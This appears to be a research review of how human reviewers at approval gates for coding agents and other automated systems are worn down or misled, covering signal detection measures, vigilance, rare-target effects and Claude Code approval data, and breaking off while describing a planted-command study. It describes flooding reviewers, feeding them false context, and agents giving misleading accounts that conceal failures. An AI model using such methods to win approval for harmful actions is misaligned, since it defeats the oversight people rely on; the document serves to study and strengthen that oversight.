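# How human reviewers of automated decisions are manipulated: fatigue, false context and social engineering

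## What human reviewers do, and how their judgement is measured

Many automated systems do routine work on their own but wait for a person to approve riskier steps. A coding agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer, stops before it deletes a directory. Payment software holds a large transfer until someone in the accounts department releases it. A reviewer is the person who must approve or reject the decision or action before it takes effect, and an approval gate is the point at which the system pauses for the reviewer's answer. Escalation means sending an action to the reviewer instead of letting it run automatically.

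Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields now regard such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Oversight works only if the reviewer is paying attention, has accurate information and feels free to refuse. Reviewer manipulation is the use of overload, deception or pressure to get a reviewer to approve a harmful action.

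### One action, from proposal to execution

Anthropic documents the approval gate of its coding agent, Claude Code, in detail. For example, a programmer asks for a bug fix, and the agent proposes to run the project's tests with `npm test`. Before the command runs, software outside the model checks it against rules written by the programmer or employer. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A broad deny rule therefore blocks a command even where a narrower rule would allow it. Commands on a built-in read-only list, such as those that list the files in a directory, normally run without an approval prompt.

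In the product's manual mode, a command that no rule has settled goes to the programmer for review. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a notice that it requires approval. The programmer can answer yes; yes, without being asked again about commands of this form; yes, with a switch to a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews commands; or no. The command runs after any yes. If the programmer answers no without giving a reason, the agent stops. If the programmer types a reason, the agent receives it and continues working.

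Someone who wants a bad command approved could intervene at almost any point in this sequence. The agent's proposals depend on what it has read, which may include web pages and files written by strangers. The escalation rules determine how many requests reach the reviewer and how many of those are trivial. The software that decides what to escalate is called a guard. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes two hypothetical guards, one that escalates five actions a day and one that escalates five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the busier guard's reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a malicious action late in the queue may get less attention than it would have had among five. The busier guard is therefore not necessarily safer, though most people would say it is. This is a thought experiment, and Turan's own results on fatigue come from simulation,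 but it shows why the reviewer's reliability depends partly on the guard.

The display also limits what the reviewer can know. The Model Context Protocol is a standard through which language models call outside tools. Its specification recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, and requires applications to treat the tool's annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A reviewer who saw only the annotations would be relying on a description written by whoever made the tool.

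A reviewer's answer can also apply to later actions. When a programmer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, the software normally saves a rule that holds in later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. If that approval was a mistake, the rule will also allow later commands that no reviewer sees.

Gates in other fields differ mostly in what the reviewer can check independently. Gaube and colleagues discuss the case of an AI tool that marks suspect regions on a head scan and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. The radiologist can look at the scan, disagree and change the report. An accounts clerk can check less, because the screen shows a payee, an amount and an invoice, but not whether the supplier really sent that invoice.

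In public administration, reviewers often sign off judgements about people. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a welfare system that should pass a case to an official when income records conflict with the income an applicant declared. It also describes a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS regards a decision as effectively automated when an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias).

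### Fatigue, false context and social engineering

According to Gaube and colleagues, a person needs to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly to monitor an AI system successfully. To intervene, the person also needs authority, skill and willingness. These requirements help show how the three main routes to a bad approval differ, although the match is loose.

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate, whatever the psychological cause. The reviewer fails to notice evidence of harm that is on the screen. An attacker can try to cause this by flooding, which means deliberately increasing the number of requests or alerts the reviewer must handle.

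False context is information at the approval gate that misrepresents the action, its origin or its effects. Alertness is a weak defence against it, because a reviewer who reads a false description carefully will still approve the action if they have no other source to compare it with.

Social engineering means getting people to act against their own or their organisation's interest through pretexts, trust or pressure. Suppose the accounts clerk notices that the payee is new and the amount odd, and then releases the transfer anyway because the finance director has apparently written to say that the deal closes at five. The clerk had the information and noticed it. What gave way was the interpretation, or the willingness to hold up the finance director. (If the message was a forgery, the clerk also had a false account of where the request came from, so a single attack can use more than one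 route.)

Reviewers can become fatigued without an attacker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve prompt after prompt to keep an agent working and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports much the same behaviour among Claude Code users. Organisations can unintentionally make this worse, for instance by setting productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, which Gaube and colleagues list among the obstacles to oversight. Nobody in these cases is trying to get a harmful action approved, so the decline in attention does not count as manipulation.

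A reviewer's failure rate in ordinary use can be far lower than their failure rate under attack. Suppose a reviewer reads nine requests in ten carefully, catches every harmful one among those, and approves the tenth without checking it. If harmful requests arise by accident, about one in ten gets past the reviewer. An attacker who can arrange for a harmful request to arrive as the tenth will get it past every time.

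The manipulator might be an outsider with no access to the system, who plants text where an agent will read it or contacts the reviewer directly. It might also be the person making the request, such as a supplier, a benefits applicant or a colleague who wants a change approved by the end of the day. Requesters have an advantage over outsiders because they normally supply the information the reviewer uses to decide.

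Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can produce misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including stated reasoning that does not match what drove an action and reports that conceal failures. It is arguable whether this counts as manipulation, because the same false summary could result from a plain error, from text that an outsider planted, or from training that rewarded reports people liked. The reviewer sees the same summary in each case and cannot tell the cause from the screen.

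### Hits, misses and false alarms

One way to check on reviewers is to count how often they approve requests. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone could result from excellent reviewing or almost none, because it doesn't account for what the users were approving.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for people who look for errors in the output of AI systems. At an approval gate, the signal is a harmful request. Rejecting a harmful request is a hit, approving one is a miss, and rejecting a harmless request is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer rejects,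 and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless requests they reject.

The theory assumes that every request leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions vary, but harmful requests look more suspicious on average. The reviewer rejects whatever looks more suspicious than some threshold. Two quantities then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from harmful requests and the average from harmless ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual estimates, which assume that both kinds of impression follow bell curves of equal width:

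d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a proportion p of the area lies. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.02) is about −2. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer rejects harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, which is no better than chance. A positive c means that the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before rejecting a request.

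Now suppose that 1,000 requests arrive, of which 10 are harmful, and that two reviewers each reject 30.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected, of 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless requests rejected, of 990 | 21 | 29 |
| Hit rate H | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Criterion c | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
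| Correct answers | 97.8% | 96.2% |

For reviewer A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.021) is −2.03, so d′ is 1.28 + 2.03, or about 3.3. For reviewer B, d′ is −1.28 + 1.89, or about 0.6. The two have the same approval rate, even though A stops nearly every harmful request and B stops hardly any.

Accuracy is not much better as a measure. The two reviewers differ by 1.6 percentage points, and a third who approved all 1,000 requests without reading them would beat both, with 99% correct. The trouble is that accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Turan, scoring the guard's decisions, charges 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked and 1 for a needless interruption. At those prices reviewer A's errors cost 71, reviewer B's cost 479, and approving everything costs 500. (Turan chose the ratio of 50 to 1 and did not measure it, and the order partly depends on it.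 Reviewer A is already the cheapest of the three at 3 to 1, but reviewer B beats approving everything only if a miss costs more than 29 times as much as a false alarm.)

Although d′ already separates A from B, c is also needed because a reviewer can fail while d′ stays the same. Suppose A can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but becomes reluctant to reject, and c rises from 0.4 to about 1.65. A now catches 5 of the 10 harmful requests and rejects almost no harmless ones. Pressure from a superior would probably raise c in this way, while false context should lower d′, because it makes harmful requests look like harmless ones. Fatigue could plausibly do either.

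Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, while three other groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But the groups with recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the people working alone, so they needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the size of the shift may be different at approval gates, but a reviewer's standard of evidence can still change there without affecting the accuracy figures.

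The sign of c can mislead anyone comparing studies, because its meaning depends on what each study counts as a hit. Benk and Miller count finding the theme as a hit, so a lower c means a greater readiness to say yes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns language models that check other models' work, counts rejecting an error as a hit, as in the table above, so a lower c there means a greater readiness to say no.

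Computing d′ also requires knowing which requests were harmful. Turan notes that banks can usually find this out eventually, because fraud can be verified after the fact. It is much less clear which of a coding agent's actions are harmful. Turan had a language model play three reviewers of different temperament and label 125 actions as safe, needing approval, or to be blocked. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but wherever they disagree, whether a decision counts as a hit or a false alarm depends on whose labels are used.

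d′ is also unreliable when there are few harmful requests. With only 10, a single extra miss takes reviewer A from a d′ of 3.3 to about 2.9, if A still rejects 30 requests in all. If A caught all 10, H would be 1 and z(H) infinite. Researchers avoid this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. But for the reviewer who approved all 1,000 requests unread, this correction makes H 0.5/11 and F 0.5/991, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. That is well above reviewer B's d′, even though B caught at least one harmful request, and it results purely from having 10 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones. A reliable d′ needs far more than 10 harmful requests, and where real ones are this rare, an organisation would have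 to plant most of them itself.

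## How repetition, rarity and long watches make reviewers miss things

The rarity of harmful requests makes d′ hard to estimate. It also changes how reviewers decide, even when they are rested and have just started work. At least four processes can reduce scrutiny as requests accumulate, and rest would help with only some of them, although people tend to attribute missed requests to fatigue.

| Process | What causes it | What it predicts | What should reverse it |
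|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Continuous watching for infrequent signals | Detections fall with time on watch, mostly in the first half-hour | A break, an interruption, feedback on results |
| Low-prevalence effect | Harmful items are rare, so the reviewer expects harmless ones | Misses rise with rarity, even in rested people | More frequent harmful items, or a belief that they are frequent |
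| Habituation | The same stimulus repeats without consequence | The response weakens to that stimulus and to ones like it | A change in the stimulus, or time away from it |
| Decision fatigue | The mental effort of earlier decisions | The reviewer picks the easy or default option more often | A rest from deciding |

A reviewer at the end of a long shift may be subject to all four, having watched for hours, seen hardly any harmful requests, answered the same dialog box hundreds of times and made many decisions. A count of misses by time of day can't separate these causes, so the most useful evidence comes from studies that changed one and held the others steady.

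### Long watches

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection during prolonged watching for infrequent signals. Psychologists began to study it because British airborne radar observers in the Second World War missed more blips from German submarines the longer they watched their screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, points out that the observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

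In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step a second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

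*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more gradually for the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments with other tasks found a similar pattern, with the decline usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it occurring in the first 15.

A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Mackworth also had one group wait for telephone instructions while they watched. The only message came after an hour and told them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. He told another group to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone, but this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the phone call as an interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had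 no effect. That seems plausible, though this call both interrupted people and urged them to try harder.

Researchers still disagree about why watchers detect fewer signals over time. Watchers might become worse at telling signals from non-signals, which would lower d′, or they might want more evidence before reporting a signal, which would raise c. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that detection rates alone cannot separate the two. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter and J. Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell.

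Parasuraman later narrowed the disagreement by concluding from the published studies that d′ falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. In his own listening experiment, hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, which points to a rising c, but d′ fell only where a fast pace was combined with a memory comparison. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, including many slow or undemanding tasks.

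Thomson and colleagues object that many such losses could be an artefact of too few false alarms. Suppose a watcher's true d′ stays at 3 while c rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Hits fall from 69% to 50%. In 100 harmless events, the watcher would raise an average of 0.6 false alarms before the change and 0.1 after it, so quite possibly none in either period. With no false alarms in either period, the measured false-alarm rate stays the same, and the usual formula, with its correction for zero counts, gives a drop in d′ of about 0.5 even though the true d′ hasn't changed.

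To test the idea, Thomson's team asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, they mixed in the names of animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers grouped all the non-target words together, d′ seemed to fall over time. When they compared the targets only with the names of other animals, c rose and d′ stayed the same.

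Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts but think it goes too far to reject them all. They also raise a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while. Someone who is daydreaming reports no signals and raises no false alarms, which in the data looks much like a stricter criterion combined with a lower d′. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses rather than of lost sensitivity. The decline itself is very well established, but Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* (2026) that its cause remains a central open question after more than 75 years.

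The decline in detections over a long watch probably matters less at an approval gate than these experiments suggest. The skips in Mackworth's clock test were gone in a second, but an approval prompt normally stays on the screen until somebody answers it, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view. The clock test is a better model of someone watching an agent's actions scroll past who is supposed to interrupt if one looks wrong.

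Part of the decrement may also come from learning, even if it looks like tiredness. People start a watch expecting more signals than arrive, and they report fewer as they learn how few there are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this explanation for much of the rise in the criterion.

### Rare targets

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes it from the vigilance problem because a radiologist or airport screener examines an image that stays visible until they choose to move on. A reviewer's work is much closer to this than to a vigilance task.

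In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

When targets are rare, searchers become less willing to say "present". Rarity affects their ability to recognise targets far less, if at all. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets appeared 1% to 30% of the time with one in which they appeared 40% to 60% of the time. Rarity moved the criterion, which reflects willingness, towards "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations of the participants' scores (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a figure that is not in the units of c itself. The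 difference in d′, which reflects ability, was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37). Some individual experiments, including *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, do find a small loss of d′, but the criterion moved much further in those too.

The 1.80 figure is probably too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if journals were less likely to publish weak results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had enough data to analyse. Most of the experiments put targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%, although in breast screening only three or four women in a thousand have cancer. But the direction of the shift is hard to doubt. Caruso and colleagues expect nearly all future studies to find it too, and they found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

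A stricter criterion is a reasonable response to rarity, at least if misses and false alarms matter equally. Signal detection theory gives the value of c that minimises the total cost of errors:

c = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

Here p is the share of harmful requests and ln is the natural logarithm. For a reviewer with a d′ of 3, the formula gives the following.

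| Harmful share p | Best c, equal costs | Harmful requests missed | Best c, a miss costs 50 times as much | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 7% | −1.3 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 15% | −0.8 | 1% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 51% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 2.1 | 72% | 0.8 | 23% |

When only 1% of requests are harmful, a reviewer who wants only to be right as often as possible should let half of the harmful ones through, even when fully alert. The searchers in the 2005 experiment missed 7% of targets when targets were common and 30% when they were rare. If their d′ was near 3, they became more willing to miss targets, as they should have if misses and false alarms were equally bad, but by less than that assumption implies.

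If missing a harmful request is 50 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, the ratio Turan used for the guard's errors, then the best criterion is close to neutral when 1% of requests are harmful. A reviewer using it misses only one harmful request in ten, but also rejects about 4% of the harmless ones. Since nearly all requests are harmless, about four in five of the rejections are mistakes. The reviewer would need some confidence to keep rejecting requests at that rate in front of impatient colleagues.

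Rarity suggests another reading of Turan's two guards, one of which escalates five actions a day and the other five hundred. If one action in each day's batch is harmful, then 20% of the first reviewer's requests are harmful and 0.2% of the second's. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the table gives miss rates of 15% for the first reviewer and 72% for the second, even when neither is tired.

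*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among those who show it. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that raised detection was short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback. False alarms also rose, as expected if the remedy worked by shifting the criterion back. Rest breaks probably do very little to reduce the effect, because harmful items are just as rare afterwards.

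Feedback can also make things worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards "absent" was almost one standard deviation larger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. They suggest that a long run of correct "absent" answers teaches people how rare the targets are. In Mackworth's experiments, however, feedback on performance reduced the decline. So telling reviewers how they did on every request might help them stay alert but also teach them to approve.

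Part of the effect may be a motor habit. When "absent" is nearly always the answer, people get used to pressing that key and press it too early. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that this accounts for the effect in some circumstances. A reviewer who has pressed "approve" two hundred times in a row could easily do the same.

A serious objection to applying these results to approval gates is that most of them come from visual search, in which a person looks for one object among others. A reviewer's task is often closer to classification, such as deciding whether a command is acceptable. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people classified items one at a time, without feedback, while one category became rarer. As it became rarer, people put more borderline items into it. A reviewer who did the same would reject more harmless requests as harmful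 ones became rarer.

Feedback seems to determine whether people miss more targets or fewer when targets are rare. When experimenters gave feedback in classification tasks, people again missed more, which is the usual low-prevalence effect. Reviewers seldom learn whether each approval was correct, but they usually see that nothing bad happened and may take that as confirmation. If so, approval gates should behave more like the experiments with feedback, though visual search research alone can't establish whether they do.

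### The same prompt again

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. A person who moves to a house near a railway stops noticing the trains. Users can stop noticing a software warning in the same way, because each time the same box appears, they dismiss it and nothing happens.

The low-prevalence effect depends on how few requests are harmful, however varied they look, while habituation depends on how much each prompt looks like the last. Habituation would occur even if reviewers had no idea how common harmful requests were. Someone who has stopped reading one kind of warning should still notice one that looks and sounds different. They should also respond to the old warning again, at least partly, after some time away from it.

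Psychologists have long suspected that habituation contributes to the vigilance decrement. J. Mackworth proposed this explanation based on research into how the brain responds less to a repeated event. In the 1970s Michael Posner suggested that a fast stream of events makes people worse at processing whatever resembles those events, whereas a slow stream makes them less alert in general. He supported the link to habituation with a graph that plotted detection rates and electrical brain responses against the time between stimuli. Klein and Feltmate later found that the two sets of data came from different experiments, one visual and one auditory, which Posner's graph did not distinguish. They redrew the graph with the two sets marked, but it is at most suggestive evidence for the link.

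If Posner was right, reviewers are most likely to miss harmful requests that look like routine ones. This is a problem for approval gates, because designers normally give every prompt the same layout. In Claude Code's manual mode, a request to delete a directory looks much like a request to run the tests, so a user who has stopped reading routine requests has few cues that a new one is dangerous.

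Changing how prompts look should help with habituation, but it doesn't make harmful prompts less rare. A reviewer who looks closely at every prompt may still expect it to be harmless and demand a lot of evidence before rejecting it. An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the appearance of prompts for one group and the share of harmful prompts for another.

### Alerts that are mostly false

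Hospitals and security teams had this problem long before coding agents existed. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and doctors can override the warning. Analysts in a security operations centre must investigate each alert about suspicious network traffic as a possible attack. Most of these alerts are false positives, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. Staff in both fields call it alert fatigue when people start dismissing alerts without much thought.

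The override rate, the share of alerts that people dismiss, is a poor measure of how much reviewers miss. Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless events. In a million events, it flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 harmless events. Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real, so an analyst who made no mistakes would dismiss 99% of them. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would have an override rate only one percentage point higher.

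The same goes for doctors. A warning about combining two drugs may be accurate in general and still not matter for a patient who has taken both for years without trouble. Someone has to check the patient's record to judge whether an override was right. Approval rates for coding agents also don't show whether the approvals were right.

Analysts can be right in most of their overrides and still miss many attacks, because the detector's false alerts make real attacks rare among the alerts they see. In the example, about 1% of alerts are real attacks, the same prevalence as in the harder condition of the 2005 experiment. If the analysts have a d′ of 3 and treat both kinds of error as equally bad, then by the formula above they would catch about 48 of the 99 attacks that reach them.

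Now suppose the security team makes the detector less sensitive, so that it catches only 90% of attacks but raises a tenth as many false alerts. About 8% of alerts are now real, and the analysts relax their criterion and catch about 68 of the 90 attacks that reach them. The worse detector produces the better result. This depends on how the analysts weigh their errors, though. If they treat a miss as 50 times worse than a false alarm, they catch about 89 attacks with the first detector and 88 with the second, so the choice hardly affects security, but the second detector saves them some 9,000 alerts. (These are calculations from the theory, and real analysts may adjust less neatly.)

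### Whether deciding wears people out

Decision fatigue is the idea that the mental effort of making decisions makes later ones worse. It predicts that people will choose easy or safe options more often as they make more decisions. The safe option for a parole judge is to refuse parole, while the easy option for a reviewer at an approval gate is usually to approve.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. As *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* recounts, Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that prisoners whose cases came up early in the day were much more likely to get parole, and that the chance of parole returned to its early-morning level after a lunch break. The researchers believed the order of cases was more or less random, and they took the pattern to mean that tired judges default to refusing parole.

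According to *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), critics mostly argued that the effect was exaggerated. A later replication, still unpublished, found a weaker effect, and some other studies of judges support the effect while others don't. The order of cases matters so much because someone usually schedules them. If weaker applications tend to come up just before a break, the parole rate will fall before breaks even if the judges never tire.

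The theory behind decision fatigue is also in doubt. It grew out of Roy Baumeister's strength model, in which self-control draws on a limited mental resource that runs down with use. Psychologists call this ego depletion, and large attempts to replicate it have found little or no effect. Decision fatigue could still be real, since people might cut corners late in the day simply because thinking has become unpleasant.

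Many studies seem to support decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare. One of the others drew on more than 600,000 earnings forecasts by financial analysts and found that accuracy fell when analysts issued many forecasts in a day. Andersson and colleagues find the literature as a whole unconvincing because most of it relies on patterns found in existing records, and few researchers specified in advance what would count as fatigue. Researchers can therefore read opposite results as fatigue, such as doctors prescribing more antibiotics in the afternoon and surgeons recommending fewer operations.

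One study used data from a Swedish telephone service on which nurses rate how urgently callers need care. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and rules of analysis before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, to be on the safe side, and would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint.

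The main comparison used the early-afternoon overlap between shifts, when nurses near the end of the morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived. The first group had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about 4 calls for the second. Both groups took calls from the same queue in practically random order, so neither had harder cases. A second comparison was between busy runs of calls just before and just after a break.

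Neither comparison showed the predicted effect. The odds that a nurse gave their usual rating were 7% higher for the tired group in the first comparison and 9% lower before a break in the second, and both estimates were compatible with no difference. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as under the predicted effect.

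In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and to 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the likely reason is that different people call at midnight, partly because their local clinics are closed. Another team might have published the difference as decision fatigue.

This is strong evidence against a large effect in that kind of work, but there could still be a smaller or different effect at an approval gate. The nurses handled about 21 calls in a typical shift, each lasting several minutes, with software to guide them. A reviewer may answer many more prompts, spending only seconds on each. The study also measured which ratings nurses chose, not whether those ratings were right. If tired nurses made more errors in both directions, their average ratings could have stayed similar, though such errors should also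 have made them depart from their usual ratings.

Decision fatigue therefore has the weakest support of the four explanations. The low-prevalence effect is the strongest explanation for misses at an approval gate. Experimenters have produced it simply by making targets rarer, in tasks where the material stays in view, and have found it in professionals as well as students. The vigilance decrement is just as well established for people who monitor a system live. Habituation to repeated stimuli is well known, but it is harder to say how much it adds at a gate beyond the effect of rarity. Organisations can easily arrange shorter shifts and more breaks, but these do not make harmful requests less rare, so they leave the cause of the low-prevalence effect in place.

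## What people approve when a coding agent asks permission

Watching radar screens, scanning baggage and nursing by telephone are only loosely comparable to approving a coding agent's requests. For coding agents, there are direct counts of what people approve, and one large experiment showed a dangerous command to people who expected ordinary ones. Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the agent in question, but several outside groups have also studied how people supervise agents.

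### What the prompt shows, and how users get rid of it

When Claude Code asks permission to run a shell command, the prompt doesn't show what the command will do to the files on the computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step. Anyone who approves it authorises whatever code that file contains.

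Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In another of their examples, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it with a tool called `sed`, and searched the result. The user could approve and choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, which can rewrite any file the user is able to change.

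Coding agents also differ in when they ask permission. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before their editing tools changed a project file, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not.

Users can remove prompts a few at a time with allow rules. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(git log *)` covers only the command that lists past changes to a project, whereas `Bash(git *)` covers everything the version-control program git can do, including discarding work. A rule for a programming language, such as `Bash(python:*)`, allows more than it appears to, because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. Anthropic treats such rules as practically equivalent to allowing every command.

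In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, but it isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets the agent run almost anything.

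Bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts, even for changes to Claude Code's own settings folder. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments where the agent can't do damage. A quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode. Some of them presumably run in isolation, but Anthropic gives no breakdown.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default, so that a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. It is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Users still see a prompt if they have written a rule that requires one, or if the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Prompts that follow a run of blocks are much more likely to involve something harmful than the prompts people were used to, so approving them out of habit would be especially dangerous. Anthropic published the approval figures below before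 the default changed.

### Users reject plans far more often than commands

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the rejection rate had more than halved. This may not be a real trend, because Anthropic doesn't give the period or sample behind either figure. Auto mode also became available in the meantime, so the people who still answered prompts in August may have been a different group. The spread of allow rules should, if anything, have lowered the approval rate, because people tend to write rules for the commands they always approve, leaving prompts for the less routine ones.

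Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests, but the same users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This difference is one reason Anthropic suspects that many users approve permission requests by reflex.

Much of this contrast has innocent explanations. Rejecting a plan is the normal way to improve it, since the button reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change. A user can also dislike a plan because it is too complicated or misses the point, reasons that don't apply to a request to run the tests. Users also get different information in the two cases. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies how agents present requests and finds that most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. Plans and previews of file changes are the most informative, but agents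 seldom show them when asking for approval of individual commands.

Real coding sessions also suggest that users object freely once they can see something wrong. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model did the labelling, and developers who publish their logs are probably not typical. People who object in half of all turns are clearly paying some attention to the agent, though apparently more to its results than to the commands it runs to produce them.

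None of these rates measures how many harmful commands people miss. To measure that, researchers have to plant commands that reviewers should reject.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its auto mode classifier.

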